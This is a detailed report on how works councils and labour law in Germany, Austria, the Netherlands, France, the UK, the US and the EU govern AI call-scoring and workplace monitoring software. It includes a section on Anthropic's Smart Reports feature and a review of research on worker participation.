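| Subject | Possible clause | Can the council insist? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Coaching only, with no effect on pay during a six-month pilot | Yes |
| Criteria | An annex lists each criterion and its weight, and excludes tone of voice | Yes, under section 94(2) |
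| Coverage | The software scores 20 randomly chosen calls per agent each month | Yes |
| Access | Coaches see individual scores, managers only team averages | Yes |
| Threshold | Both sides set it after seeing the counts of right and wrong flags | Probably |
| Review | A person listens to every flagged call, and the agent can dispute the flag | Probably |
| Updates | Talks reopen if an update changes the share of flagged calls on a fixed test set by more than one percentage point | Probably |
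| Storage | The company deletes recordings after 90 days | Probably not, after the Hesse ruling |
| Evidence | The company won't use scores in court | No |
| Training | The company may train models only on calls that both sides have approved | Unsettled |

The clause on coverage responds to the 2017 ruling and would also reduce wrong flags. Scoring all 10,000 calls at the middle threshold would give each of fifty agents about ten wrong flags a month. A sample of 20 calls per agent would contain 1,000 calls, about 20 of them bad. The scorer would flag 18 of the bad calls and 49 good ones, so each agent would get roughly one wrong flag a month. Someone could listen to all 67 flagged calls in about eleven hours.

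With this sample, the company would catch only 18 of the 200 bad calls in a typical month. If it mainly wants to find customers who got wrong information, it could score every call, store the results without the agent's name and ring the customers back. The council would want to check that nobody could restore the names, for example by matching call times with the shift rota. It is uncertain whether a court would accept either version, but both are easier to defend than scoring every call under the agent's name.

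The updates clause depends on the fixed test set, which lets the company run the old and new versions on the same calls and compare them in an afternoon. Otherwise, the council would have to rely on the supplier's word that nothing important had changed. If the flag rate rises by one percentage point, 10,000 calls produce a hundred extra flags, most of them probably wrong. The test should also compare groups of agents, because a model could flag one accent more often and another less often without changing the total.

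### Training on staff records

No published German ruling seems to settle whether a works council has a say when a company uses staff records only to train a model. Section 87 covers the introduction and use of a device, and the telecoms company could argue that training does not use a device on the agents, because they would take calls as before while engineers worked with old recordings.

The council's best argument probably comes from the agreement it made years earlier, when the company introduced call recording. The company needed that agreement because the recording system can itself be used to monitor agents. If the agreement allows recordings only for complaints and for coaching new staff, using them to train a scorer breaks it, and the council can go to court. If it allows recordings for "training purposes", the company could argue that this includes training a model.

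Without such a clause, the council could argue that the training process is a monitoring device. In 1984 the Federal Labour Court held, in a case about technicians' service reports, that computer analysis of records can count as monitoring even if people wrote the records by hand. Training gives every old call a predicted mark. If the files still contain the agents' names, anyone with access could use the predictions to rank the agents, so the process is capable of monitoring them. The argument is much weaker if the company removes the names and an outside supplier does the training, although a voice or a familiar story can still identify someone at a small site.

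Section 94(2) helps the council only if the company uses the scorer to assess its own staff. In that case the marked calls determine the assessment criteria, and the council has a strong claim to discuss which calls are included. If the company only sells the scorer to other firms, councils at those firms could negotiate over its use but would have no say in the recordings used to train it.

Reusing old recordings for a new purpose is a data protection question, so an employer could also cite the Hesse ruling to argue that the conciliation board has no power over it. The council would reply that it wants to control a future means of assessment, not the data handling itself. That reply is convincing for a scorer that the company intends to use on the same agents, but much less so for a model that learns to operate dropdown menus.

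The council keeps its right to information in any case, because it has to check that the employer obeys privacy law. *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus*, published by the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, the foundation of the German trade union federation, proposes the more ambitious step of involving councils before a model is built, through a moderated "specification dialogue" in which they could help shape algorithmic systems. Such a dialogue would suit the call scorer well, but a council can't force an employer to hold one. For now, a council that wants a say in training should get it written into the agreement on recording, while the employer still needs the council's signature.

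### Workplaces without a council

All of this requires a works council, which most German workplaces don't have. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*, a news agency report of September 2026, cites a study by the employer-friendly German Economic Institute that found councils in only 7% of workplaces. These are mostly large workplaces, so councils represent about one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996.

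Software can make it harder for workers to have a council. In 2026 the Federal Labour Court ruled on a company that directs its delivery riders through an app and has no local management. It decided that the company's delivery areas can't elect their own councils. German law ties a council to a workplace that somebody runs, and the company ran these areas through the app and a distant office. Riders might still vote for a council at the office that manages them, but they would then depend on representatives in another city. They have an unusually strong need for a say because an app already gives them their orders.

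Even a strong council represents only current staff, not former colleagues or people at other firms whose recordings trained the model. Ernesto Klengel, who directs a labour law institute at the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, writes in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that councils do their best to limit the risks of AI, but that standards reaching beyond the single company are indispensable in the medium term. A sector-wide agreement could, for example, make suppliers disclose how they tested call-scoring software, information that a five-person council in one call centre would struggle to get.

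### The dispute over delay

Employers complain that codetermination takes too long. GÖRG claims that negotiations over an IT system typically take months and are mostly about data protection. Ius Laboris estimates that 80% of IT applications allow conclusions about users' performance or conduct, so under the "able to monitor" test, a council can demand negotiations over most office software. The law firm Luther accuses some councils of obstructing projects on principle. In its comments on the 2021 reform, BVAU, an association of in-house employment lawyers, called the effort "immense" and complained that many agreements merely establish that the employer won't evaluate any performance data. It expected the right to an AI expert to add to the cost.

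The employers' federation BDA wants the law changed to set deadlines for negotiations and to let employers decide provisionally in urgent cases without waiting for the conciliation board, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Its president, Rainer Dulger, warns that lost orders and delayed digitalisation will eventually lead to job losses.

The metalworkers' union IG Metall, many of whose members sit on works councils, rejects this. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *IG Metall* quotes its board member André Arenz, who argues that councils protect employees' health and prevent managers from making decisions at their expense. He also claims that companies with codetermination do better work, but the report gives no evidence for this. Slides by Gerst, also of IG Metall, list the common objections that participation raises costs and delays projects, and add that councils rarely have enough time or information.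 The law frees a council member from ordinary work full time only in workplaces with at least 200 employees, so in a smaller call centre, the person reading the supplier's technical documents may also have to take calls.

Neither side has good figures on how long negotiations take. Lawyers who advise employers see the disputes that go wrong, and unions have an incentive to play them down. The best available evidence is a 2025 telephone survey by Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), reported in *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, which covered managers at 440 workplaces with works councils and council representatives at 233 of them. As in the previous year, they found two groups of workplaces. In one, managers regularly involve the council when they introduce technology, while in the other they don't, and the two sides clash over the length of pilots, outside expertise, performance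 monitoring and the handling of data. Ranft and Wannöffel, summarising this research, put about half of the workplaces in the cooperative group, mostly larger ones.

This suggests that codetermination need not be slow, but it doesn't prove that involving the council early prevents conflict. Managers may find it easier to involve a council they already get on with, and large companies can afford specialists on both sides. Only 31 of the workplaces had an agreement specifically on AI, up from four among the 385 surveyed in 2024. Since 62% used AI in regular operation, most of those using it had introduced it under general IT agreements or with no written rules.

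Employers have a point about the breadth of the test. It makes little sense for a council to put as much effort into a calendar app as into a call scorer, and a narrower right would leave it more time for the scorer. But if the right depended on what the employer intends, the council would have to rely on a promise it couldn't check, as Meta's employees did. BVAU suggests that the right should lapse if the employer makes a binding declaration that it won't use an application to monitor staff. That could work for the calendar app if the council could inspect the settings and go to court over a breach.

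Letting the employer decide alone provisionally would do more damage. By the time the conciliation board met, the call scorer might have marked every agent for half a year, and managers would have formed opinions that would remain even if the scores were deleted. The employer would also have less reason to compromise. Much of a council's influence over criteria and thresholds comes from the company wanting to start soon, and the council would lose that influence if the company could start anyway.

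Deutsche Telekom has a more promising model. Ranft and Wannöffel describe how it assesses AI systems in several stages according to how critical they are, using committees with equal numbers of management and employee representatives. The company also has an IT agreement designed to adapt as the technology changes. Sorting systems by risk could ease the review of harmless software and reserve the full procedure for tools used to judge people. But Telekom had the staff and continuous dialogue to build such committees, and a call centre with fifty employees doesn't.

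Covington expects the law to change. The governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster to introduce AI while respecting codetermination, and it expects employers' associations and unions to work out proposals. According to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026), a news report from early December, the union federation DGB and the BDA have agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities, but not on the role of codetermination.

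## Consultation and consent rights in other countries and in EU law

A German works council can delay a call-scoring system, but a conciliation board can eventually approve it over the council's objections. Austrian works councils have a final veto over the most intrusive monitoring. In the Netherlands, a judge can overrule a works council's refusal. French staff committees have a right to be heard but cannot refuse. Most British and American workers get only notice, plus whatever a union can bargain for.

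The table compares what each country's law offers at four points: when the employer introduces the software, chooses its criteria, trains a model on staff records, and uses the scores.

| Country | Introduction | Criteria | Training on staff records | Use of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Agreement or board ruling | Agreement or board ruling | Unsettled | Agreement or board ruling |
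| Austria | Veto if it touches human dignity, otherwise usually agreement or board ruling | Partly | Probably agreement or board ruling | As for introduction |
| Netherlands | Agreement or court approval | Agreement or court approval | Probably agreement or court approval | Agreement or court approval |
| France | Consultation | Consultation | Only as part of a wider project | Consultation |
| United Kingdom | Consultation in a few workplaces | Through a union | Through a union | Through a union |
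| United States | Notice in some states, bargaining with a union | Through a union | Through a union | Through a union |

### Austria

Austrian employees, like German ones, can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The Labour Constitution Act (*Arbeitsverfassungsgesetz*) requires the council's "consent" to certain measures, but this is a form of codetermination, because the council decides for the whole workforce. Section 96 (reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 96 ArbVG Zustimmungspflichtige Maßnahmen*) covers monitoring systems that affect human dignity, which have no legal effect without the council's agreement. In VwGH (1993), Austria's Administrative Court ruled out every kind of arbitration for these measures, so the council can veto them.

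Much therefore depends on whether a control touches human dignity. In VwGH (1987), the same court held that an employer can introduce controls that don't touch dignity on its own but needs the council's agreement for those that do. It also held that any agreement that violates dignity is void, so a council can't approve such a control even if it wants to. The VwGH added in 1993 that a control touches dignity if it is more intense than is typical and necessary for that kind of job. A requirement to wear a visible staff pass does not meet that test.

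Under the German test, a device only has to be able to monitor staff. Austria's Supreme Court held in OGH (2022), a case about an access system on selected doors, that this is not enough. Judges must also look at the system as the employer has actually installed it and decide whether it affects the dignity of staff. Austrian works councils therefore have a stronger right than German ones, but it covers fewer systems.

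Software that scores every call on 50 aspects, where a supervisor used to hear a handful a month, may well fall under the veto. But the word "typical" weakens the test, because if most call centres score every call, an employer can argue that its own software is no more intense than the job normally involves. The council would have to answer that a common practice isn't always necessary.

Section 96 also gives the council a veto over bonuses similar to piecework if the employer bases them on statistical methods or data collection and no collective agreement covers them. A bonus tied to an agent's scores might well count.

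An Austrian council also keeps more power than a German one after it has agreed. If an agreement under section 96 has no fixed term, either side can end it in writing at any time without notice. Its terms then stop applying, whereas in Germany they would continue. For example, a council that approved the scorer for coaching might later learn that managers were using the scores to choose whom to dismiss. It could end the agreement the same day, and the company would have to switch the scorer off.

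Software that doesn't affect dignity may still need the works council's agreement under the next section of the Act (JUSLINE, *§ 96a ArbVG Ersetzbare Zustimmung*). This section covers automated systems that process employees' personal data beyond general details and qualifications, unless the employer uses the data only to meet obligations under the law, a collective agreement or the employment contract. It also covers systems for assessing staff if they collect data that the needs of the business don't justify. In both cases an arbitration board can replace the council's agreement. An employer that has neither the agreement nor a ruling from the board is acting unlawfully, as the Supreme Court held in OGH (2006), and the council can sue to have the data system stopped or removed.

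The rule on assessment is weaker than its German counterpart. An Austrian council could object to collecting data on an agent's tone of voice, but it would struggle to object to the weight the company gives to selling. The rule on data processing may go further than German law, because it doesn't depend on whether a device can monitor anyone. Training a scorer on named agents' calls is automated processing of their personal data, so the employer would probably need the council's agreement or a board ruling before training began. The employer might argue that a one-off training run is not the introduction of a system.

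Works councils have also gone to court over data that an employer had already collected. In a case JUSLINE reports, a hospital installed fingerprint scanners as time clocks without its council's agreement. The council asked for the hospital to stop the scanning and delete the stored data. The Supreme Court agreed that the scanners affected human dignity. If call recordings were used to train a scoring model, an order to delete them would help only if it came before the training.

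In Austrian workplaces without a works council, an employer may use control measures that affect human dignity only with each employee's consent (JUSLINE, *§ 10 AVRAG Kontrollmaßnahmen*). Employees can withdraw that consent in writing at any time unless a written agreement fixes how long it lasts. On paper, this is more than most employees in Europe have, but an employer can prevent early withdrawal by including a fixed term in the consent form.

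### The Netherlands

Dutch companies with at least 50 staff must have a works council, and Article 27 of the Works Councils Act lists the decisions that need its agreement. As privacy-web.nl quotes it, the list includes rules on processing and protecting the personal data of people who work in the company, and systems "aimed at or suited to" observing attendance, behaviour or performance. The wording on systems resembles the German test. The article also covers rules on staff assessment, so the council has a say in the criteria too.

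The item on personal data probably gives the council the clearest right over training in any of these countries. A company that reuses recorded calls to build a scorer changes its rules on staff data, even if it never scores its own agents. The council could agree to training only on calls from volunteers, or refuse to let a supplier keep the recordings.

If the council refuses, the employer can ask a subdistrict court to approve the decision instead. The court may do so if the refusal was unreasonable or if the employer has weighty business reasons. An employer that goes ahead without approval from either the council or the court risks having the decision annulled if the council objects in writing within a month.

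A dispute at the airline KLM gives an idea of how judges weigh this. The council objected that the data from a new registration system wouldn't serve KLM's stated aims, and that too many people would have access to individual employees' records. The judge noted that KLM's competitors used the same or a similar system, so here too the spread of a practice made it easier to justify. He rejected anonymous data as an alternative because KLM needed to check whether staff were following the rules, and he found KLM's guarantees sufficient. A council would raise the same issues of purpose and access about a call scorer.

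### France

In French companies with at least 50 staff, the employer must consult the elected staff committee (*comité social et économique*) before introducing new technology or any means of monitoring employees. The committee can appoint an expert, and the employer pays 80% of the fee. The committee normally has one month to give an opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. If it gives none in that time, the law treats its opinion as negative. The employer can go ahead even if the opinion is negative.

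French courts strictly enforce the timing of consultation. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ruled against a company that had begun using several AI tools while it was still consulting its committee. The company called this a pilot, but the court found that it had already started to introduce the tools because staff were using them. It ordered the company to suspend the tools until the consultation was over and to pay the committee €5,000 in damages. Other French courts have since made similar orders.

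Consultation in France can therefore stop a call scorer for a while, much as codetermination does in Germany. To restart it, a German company has to offer a concession, such as a higher threshold for flags, whereas a French company only has to wait for the committee's opinion. A committee that used its two months well might still persuade the company to drop a criterion. The Nanterre ruling matters most for pilots, which employers tend to treat as harmless trials.

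French law also limits the criteria directly. An employer must tell employees beforehand how it will assess them, and the methods must be relevant to their purpose. Without the committee's help, an agent could challenge a scorer that marked her down for her accent. But she would have to bring the case herself, after the company had scored her. If the company trains a model only to sell to others, the committee has much weaker grounds for consultation, because the company isn't introducing the model at her workplace.

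### The United Kingdom and the United States

British employees have no works councils. In companies with at least 50 staff, 2% of employees, with a minimum of 15, can ask the employer to set up arrangements to inform and consult them on matters including major changes in how work is organised. Few have done so. A union can bargain over monitoring if the employer agrees to discuss it. But a union that won recognition through the legal procedure, against the employer's wishes, can compel the employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays only. Software that scores employees' calls would come under pay if it affected bonuses, but might not if it led to warnings.

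In the United States, employers with a unionised workforce must bargain over working conditions, and the federal labour board decided in 1997 that these include hidden cameras. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer may put its last offer into effect. Only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union. In workplaces without one, workers can usually expect notice at most. New York, for instance, requires employers that monitor phone calls, email or internet use to tell new recruits in writing.

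Bargaining can add limits on how employers use monitoring data. Under the national contract between the Teamsters union and the delivery company UPS, the company can't dismiss an employee solely on information from GPS tracking or a successor system, unless the employee was dishonest. UPS can still track drivers and decide what counts as a slow route. A similar clause for call-centre agents would forbid dismissal on a score alone, so somebody would at least have to listen to the calls.

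Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, cites an OECD survey in which 67% of American firms said they use software to sanction workers, against 4% in Europe. Stan attributes the gap to the law. That is plausible, but the survey can't separate the effect of works councils from that of dismissal law or management habits. European managers also have more reason not to admit using software this way.

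### Smart Reports

In October 2026 Anthropic gave employers a tool that is near the limit of what all these rights cover. *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) announced that large customers could now use Anthropic's Claude model to analyse how their staff use Claude. One customer, the website company Wix, said that each of its reports draws on tens of thousands of sessions.

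According to Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, an administrator picks a team, a period of up to 28 days, and the products to include. Claude reads a sample of the team's transcripts, sorts them into types of work, and works out what each type cost. The report lists common problems and the most expensive sessions. Its "Inefficiencies" section gives totals, without summaries, for sessions that produced nothing usable and for those that were personal or off-topic.

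The feature is off by default, and so is a separate setting that allows reports to identify people. When that setting is off, every session is attributed to "User". When it is on, a viewer can reveal names, and the system logs each time someone does. If Claude recognises that a session is about an off-limits subject, such as health, union activity, complaints of harassment, or feelings about a named person, the session counts only towards totals. Owners can let team leaders run reports on their own groups. Anthropic states that customers should not use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions.

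These protections are substantial, but the last one is an instruction to customers, not a technical barrier. Hiding names also protects people less in a small group. An administrator can open a type of work and see a one-paragraph summary of each session, with its date and product, so in a team of five, the team leader will often know whose session it was.

The Austrian union federation ÖGB objected within ten days. In ÖGB's *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* (2026), its digitalisation expert Sebastian Klocker argues that such tools could well end up monitoring and rating workers, especially as some settings allow attribution to individuals. The federation points to the works agreement that Austrian law requires when controls affect human dignity. It wants employers to involve works councils before buying software.

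Whether the veto applies probably depends on the settings, because Austrian judges look at the system as installed. If the employer can see names, a report on what each person asked an AI system over four weeks goes further than ordinary supervision, and the council has a strong case. The case is weaker if names are off and the team is large, but the employer would probably still need the council's agreement or a board ruling under section 96a, since the software processes staff data automatically. The council's safest course is an agreement that keeps names off, sets a minimum group size and lets the council read the log of when names were revealed.

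A Dutch works council could rely on the item about systems suited to observing performance. A German one could rely on Germany's similar test, at least where someone can identify who ran a session. A French employer would have to consult its committee. In Britain or the United States, an employer could usually turn the feature on after telling staff that it monitors their use of the software, and sometimes with even less.

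ÖGB's demand for involvement before purchase doesn't quite fit this case. Smart Reports was added as a new switch to a product that employers had already bought, perhaps after their councils had approved it as a writing and coding aid. A council negotiating over any AI system would benefit from requiring new talks whenever the supplier adds a function that analyses staff.

The councils also cannot easily influence the criteria for judging sessions. An engineer who spends an afternoon ruling out a faulty design may leave a session with nothing usable in it, and whether that session counts as an inefficiency depends on Anthropic's model. A council can negotiate over questions the employer adds to a report, but for the built-in sections it can only ask the employer to ignore them or leave the feature off.

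### The AI Act

EU law sets a minimum for member states that is low for most employees. A 2002 directive entitles them to information and consultation on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially, in companies with at least 50 staff or workplaces with at least 20. Member states set the details in national law.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, which would normally include the call scorer. Before using such a system, an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that it will apply to them, but they get no say in its introduction. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. Both provisions depend on the high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed to 2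 December 2027.

The EU AI Act requires developers to use training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, and to check it for bias. This could help a call-centre agent whose accent the software mishears, but it gives her no say in which calls are used for training. The Act lets member states give workers more rights.

Smart Reports would probably fall outside the high-risk category as long as customers follow Anthropic's instructions. An employer that used the reports to rate individuals would be changing the tool's purpose, and the Act could then hold it responsible as if it had developed a high-risk system. That risk may deter companies more than the instructions do.

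Since February 2025, employers in the EU may not use AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if a works council would accept emotion as a scoring criterion. It covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it therefore prohibits a model that detects anger in a call-centre agent's voice, but not one that detects "negative sentiment" in the transcript of the same call. The guidelines also allow companies to analyse customers' emotions, so an employer could judge an agent by how angry the caller was at the end of the call.

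The Act also doesn't cover software that isn't AI, so it may not apply to a fixed rule that flags every call longer than nine minutes. Stan reports that most of the tools in the OECD survey are not AI.

### The Platform Work Directive

People who find work through apps have stronger rights, at least in law. According to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*, the Platform Work Directive introduced the EU's first duties of algorithmic transparency. The directive also presumes that a platform worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Its rules on software apply whether or not the software is AI.

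The Platform Work Directive is the only one of these EU laws that requires disclosure of the criteria behind automated decisions. A platform must tell workers which data and main parameters its automated decisions take into account, and how much weight each has. A courier could learn, for example, that refusing orders counts twice as much as late deliveries. Platforms must consult their employees' representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially, and the representatives can bring in an expert. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for the expert. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and workers can demand written reasons and a review.

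Platforms may not use these systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether they will join a union. Beyond these bans, workers have no specific right over the use of their records for training. Their representatives can't refuse a system either, because the directive requires only consultation. Self-employed couriers get the information and the review, but the duty to consult employees' representatives doesn't cover them.

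A right to reasons works best when there is a definite decision to explain. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers on marketplaces such as Taskrabbit and Upwork who stay listed for months while invitations from clients dwindle. The platform has not suspended them, but they have dropped in the search results, perhaps because of a rating. Wang asks whether workers and regulators will be able to see such harm clearly enough to challenge it. Knowing the ranking weights would help a freelancer guess what had happened, but she would also need to know how her own ranking had changed over time.

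Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch was still urging governments to adopt the necessary laws (*EU*, 2026). Workers in countries that missed the deadline generally can't rely on the directive in a dispute with a private platform until their parliament passes those laws.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission plans to extend some of these protections to ordinary employees through a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. It had not published the proposal by the end of November, so the protections in that chapter were not yet public. According to Aloisi and De Stefano, Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, hoped the proposal would be adopted in early December.

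Aloisi and De Stefano, both professors of labour law, argue that workers and their representatives should know which systems their employer uses and which data and criteria shape important decisions. They say employers should assess the risks before introducing a system and while using it, and suspend it if it proves harmful. They also want the law to ban monitoring of union activity. In their view, employers should remain responsible for software they buy, and suppliers should be responsible for its defects.

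The duty on suppliers would fill a gap for even strong works councils, which negotiate only with the employer. But information about the criteria would not by itself give workers influence over them, so Aloisi and De Stefano also want collective bargaining. *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), from Finunions, the Finnish unions' office in Brussels, likewise calls for workers to have a say before new technology arrives.

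Even a generous proposal would take years to take effect, because the European Parliament and member state governments have to agree on it. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws came five years later. At that pace, a Quality Jobs Act in the form of a directive would reach call-centre agents around the end of 2031.

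## What happens when workers take part: the evidence

German works councils have had a say over monitoring technology for decades, but most research on the effects of that say covers whether staff accept new software, and very little covers whether the software becomes better at evaluating people. Giving agents a say in software that scores their calls could change what counts as a good call, limit how managers use the scores, or only make agents feel better about being scored.

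### An experiment on the design itself

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), published by the OECD, tested whether talks can change a system's design, using a simulated algorithmic management system in three German manufacturing firms. Altering the simulation changed its effects on productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed the system and agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and make the jobs better.

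The productivity result is the participants' judgement. Aloisi and De Stefano make a stronger claim when they summarise the experiment as showing that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". A group can sincerely believe that a slower pace won't reduce productivity because people make fewer mistakes, and still be wrong. Testing this would require running both designs on a real line and counting output and faults. The managers' agreement is still some evidence, since they had the most reason to object to a design that lowered productivity, but they would not be held responsible for the actual results.

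The setting probably helped too. In Germany a works council can delay a real system of this kind, so managers are used to reaching agreement with the council. Firms that volunteer for an experiment on consultation are also likely to be on good terms with their staff. Milanez wants to repeat the exercise with more participants and in other sectors and countries. A British call centre, where the employer can ignore the union's advice about software, would be a much harder test.

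### Limits on use at a logistics company

In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) studied a system in use at a company they call LogisticsCorp, which has its headquarters in Germany and more than 10,000 employees. Some of its warehouse workers wear sensors for two weeks at a time, and other sensors are fixed around the building. Software from a small supplier recognises movements such as walking, bending and lifting, and calculates walking distances, waiting times and the share of awkward postures. The researchers conducted 16 interviews, mostly with managers, engineers and data scientists at the two companies, and spent two days watching one site introduce the system.

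The works council had considerable influence on how LogisticsCorp could use the data. Its IT committee examined the software, and the company then tried it at four sites where the local councils had agreed. After the pilot, both sides signed an agreement that lets workers refuse to wear the sensors. The company may use the data only anonymously and only to improve processes, and it may not measure anyone during breaks. The software could track individuals in real time, but the agreement forbids this. Management also promised not to cut jobs. Krzywdzinski and colleagues think the talks helped persuade management not to set individual targets.

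Workers also had some power while the company was collecting data. Engineers reported that people who distrusted the sensors left them off, took them down or deliberately worked slowly, any of which ruins the measurements. Managers therefore tried to win them over, but only partly succeeded. Some workers called themselves "lab rats", and those who went along did so mostly because they trusted the council and their shift leaders, not because they understood the purpose. Before measuring, the engineers also asked workers about faulty machines, long waits and uncomfortable workstations.

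Once the company had its data, workers took no part in deciding how to act on it. An engineer described working through about 500 charts in one project, after which the engineers and the site's managers decided where to put new shelving or a packaging machine. The company also intended to use the best sites' figures to set targets for the others. The agreement protects workers from individual scores, but a target for their whole site still affects them, and they had no say in which figures make a site a good one. The council had limited the permitted uses of the data but left the criteria to the engineers.

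Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that the greater danger may be the loss of workers' involvement as knowledge moves to engineers and head office, rather than surveillance alone. Their evidence clearly shows that workers were excluded from the analysis, but it is less clear that workers were involved before the sensors arrived. The company had no workshops in which workers and managers improved processes together, and its engineers already worked from standard times. The researchers also call something like codetermination a necessary condition for worker-friendly systems. A study of one company that has codetermination can't establish this, and they rely on other people's research in Britain and the United States for comparison.

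Even so, they sensibly advise works councils to bargain for a role in using the data, as well as for privacy and limits on monitoring. At the call centre, this would mean agents joining the meeting where managers interpret last month's scores. The agents could point out that the billing system failed during the week with the worst scores.

In a study that covered telecoms call centres in Germany and Norway, the German works council was involved earlier. Its agreements require the company to consult it before buying new technology and to tell it about digital projects two years ahead. They also commit the company to using AI in ways that make working conditions better and respect privacy. A council with two years' warning can ask for changes before a supplier has fixed the criteria. The agreements don't show whether the council asked for any, or whether agents' calls are now scored differently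 as a result.

In *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) found that negotiations over AI in Europe, the Americas, Asia and Africa achieve more where the employer can't easily take the work elsewhere, where workers have support for a collective voice, and where unions organise across different groups of workers. Call centres do badly on the first condition because a company that dislikes its council's terms can send the calls to a contractor, whose agents may have no council.

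### What staff think of the software

In Britain, the union representatives whom Pannini and Benassi interviewed often gave their views too late to affect any of this. Some agents' scores dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and the suppliers' developers said it analysed only the technical content of conversations, but many representatives doubted this and suspected it might penalise accents or disadvantage neurodivergent staff. They couldn't check because staff had no clear account of the criteria, as at Co-op Legal Services.

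The agents who could challenge a score felt less negative about the software, but a successful challenge changes one agent's mark for one call, and the same criteria apply to her next call. A manager who takes time to listen to a disputed call is also probably a better manager in other ways, so her staff might have resented the software less even without the chance to challenge scores. Union representatives are a good source on what goes wrong, but they hear more from agents with a grievance than from those without one.

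Workers' feelings are also a poor guide to whether a score is right. In an experiment with 382 workers, an AI manager gave lower ratings than a human one and cut wages by 40%, yet the workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. They reacted less emotionally to a machine's evaluation than to a person's. If workers can take a pay cut that large so calmly, contentment among call-centre workers is weak evidence that the system scoring them is accurate.

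The largest body of evidence on works councils and AI comes from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, and it too is mainly about acceptance. In the first round of the institute's survey, interviewers telephoned managers at 385 German workplaces and works council members at 224 of them. *Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) compares the workplaces where management regularly involves the council in introducing new technology with those where it seldom or never does.

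| | Council regularly involved | Council seldom or never involved |
|---|---|---|
| Councils that disagree with management about using AI to monitor performance | 13% | 39% |
| Councils that get enough information from management to understand the AI | 41% | 11% |
| Councils with enough time to study it | 50% | 21% |
| Councils reporting that management also regularly involves employees | 64% | 39% |
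| Managers who think staff acceptance of AI is low | 24% | 38% |
| Council members who think staff acceptance of AI is low | 36% | 47% |

The gap in disagreements over monitoring is large, and it matters for anyone whose calls might be scored. The gap in the bottom row is small enough to be due to chance, since it compares 118 council members with 106. No employees were asked, so both acceptance rows show other people's impressions of whether employees accept the monitoring. The percentages also don't distinguish councils that agree with management about performance monitoring because they won strict limits from councils that agree because they didn't ask for any.

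Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, the English edition of the report on the second round, add that in 2025 management regularly involved 53% of councils when it introduced technology, but only 35% when it planned it. When a company plans a call-scoring system, it picks the supplier and often, without noticing, the scoring criteria. So about two-thirds of councils are usually not involved in the choices that are hardest to undo. The councils reported that ordinary employees took part in planning at 32% of workplaces.

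Among the 160 workplaces surveyed in both rounds, the number with an agreement on AI rose from 2 to 12, so the overall rise isn't just the result of asking different companies. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack counted the agreements but did not analyse their terms. Some may fix the weight of every criterion in a productivity evaluator, while others may only promise that the company will respect privacy. The share of councils that had used their right to an outside expert was 17%, against 16% a year earlier, which is low for councils that have to judge whether an error rate is acceptable.

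Press coverage has overstated the findings. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* reports that employees complain "significantly less often" of more intense work where management involves the council from the start. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack interviewed only managers and council members, and their report contains no such comparison. The report found that, among companies that saw productivity gains from AI, 47% of managers said they had used the gains to make work less intense, and 40% to reduce staff.

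### Whether the works council makes the difference

Every workplace in the Weizenbaum survey had a works council, so the survey can't show what difference a council makes. It compares good relations between managers and councils with bad ones. Cooperation was somewhat more common in information, finance and technical services, and Krzywdzinski thinks the long-standing habits of the two sides also matter. A company with good habits may introduce software more carefully whether or not anyone has a legal right to stop it.

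Cause and effect could also run the other way. Managers who want a chatbot for holiday requests can easily involve the council, while managers who want to rank call-centre agents by their calls expect a fight and put off involving it. Workplaces that involve the council would then be quieter because their software is harmless. Krzywdzinski's data weaken this explanation somewhat, since the area of the business in which a company used AI made hardly any difference to how far it involved the council. But one of those areas, "human resources", includes both the chatbot and the ranking software, so a difference between them might not show up in the data.

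Comparisons of workplaces with and without councils can also mislead, because councils are mostly found in large workplaces. Gasparro and Wiemann (2026) found that in Baden-Württemberg, a state in south-west Germany, workplaces with a council use AI more often than those without, and exporters use it more often than non-exporters. This doesn't show that a council causes a firm to buy AI, since large firms have more money for software and more uses for it.

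*Contested Transparency* (Burdin, Dughera and colleagues, 2023) uses a 2019 survey of more than 21,000 workplaces in 28 European countries, which asked whether the workplace used data analysis to monitor employees' performance. Workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to do so. The study also compares workplaces just above and just below the workforce size at which employees gain a right to representation. If that threshold is 50 employees, for example, a workplace with 52 is much like one with 48, except that it is more likely to have representatives. Workplaces above the threshold still monitored more, and the difference is probably due to representation.

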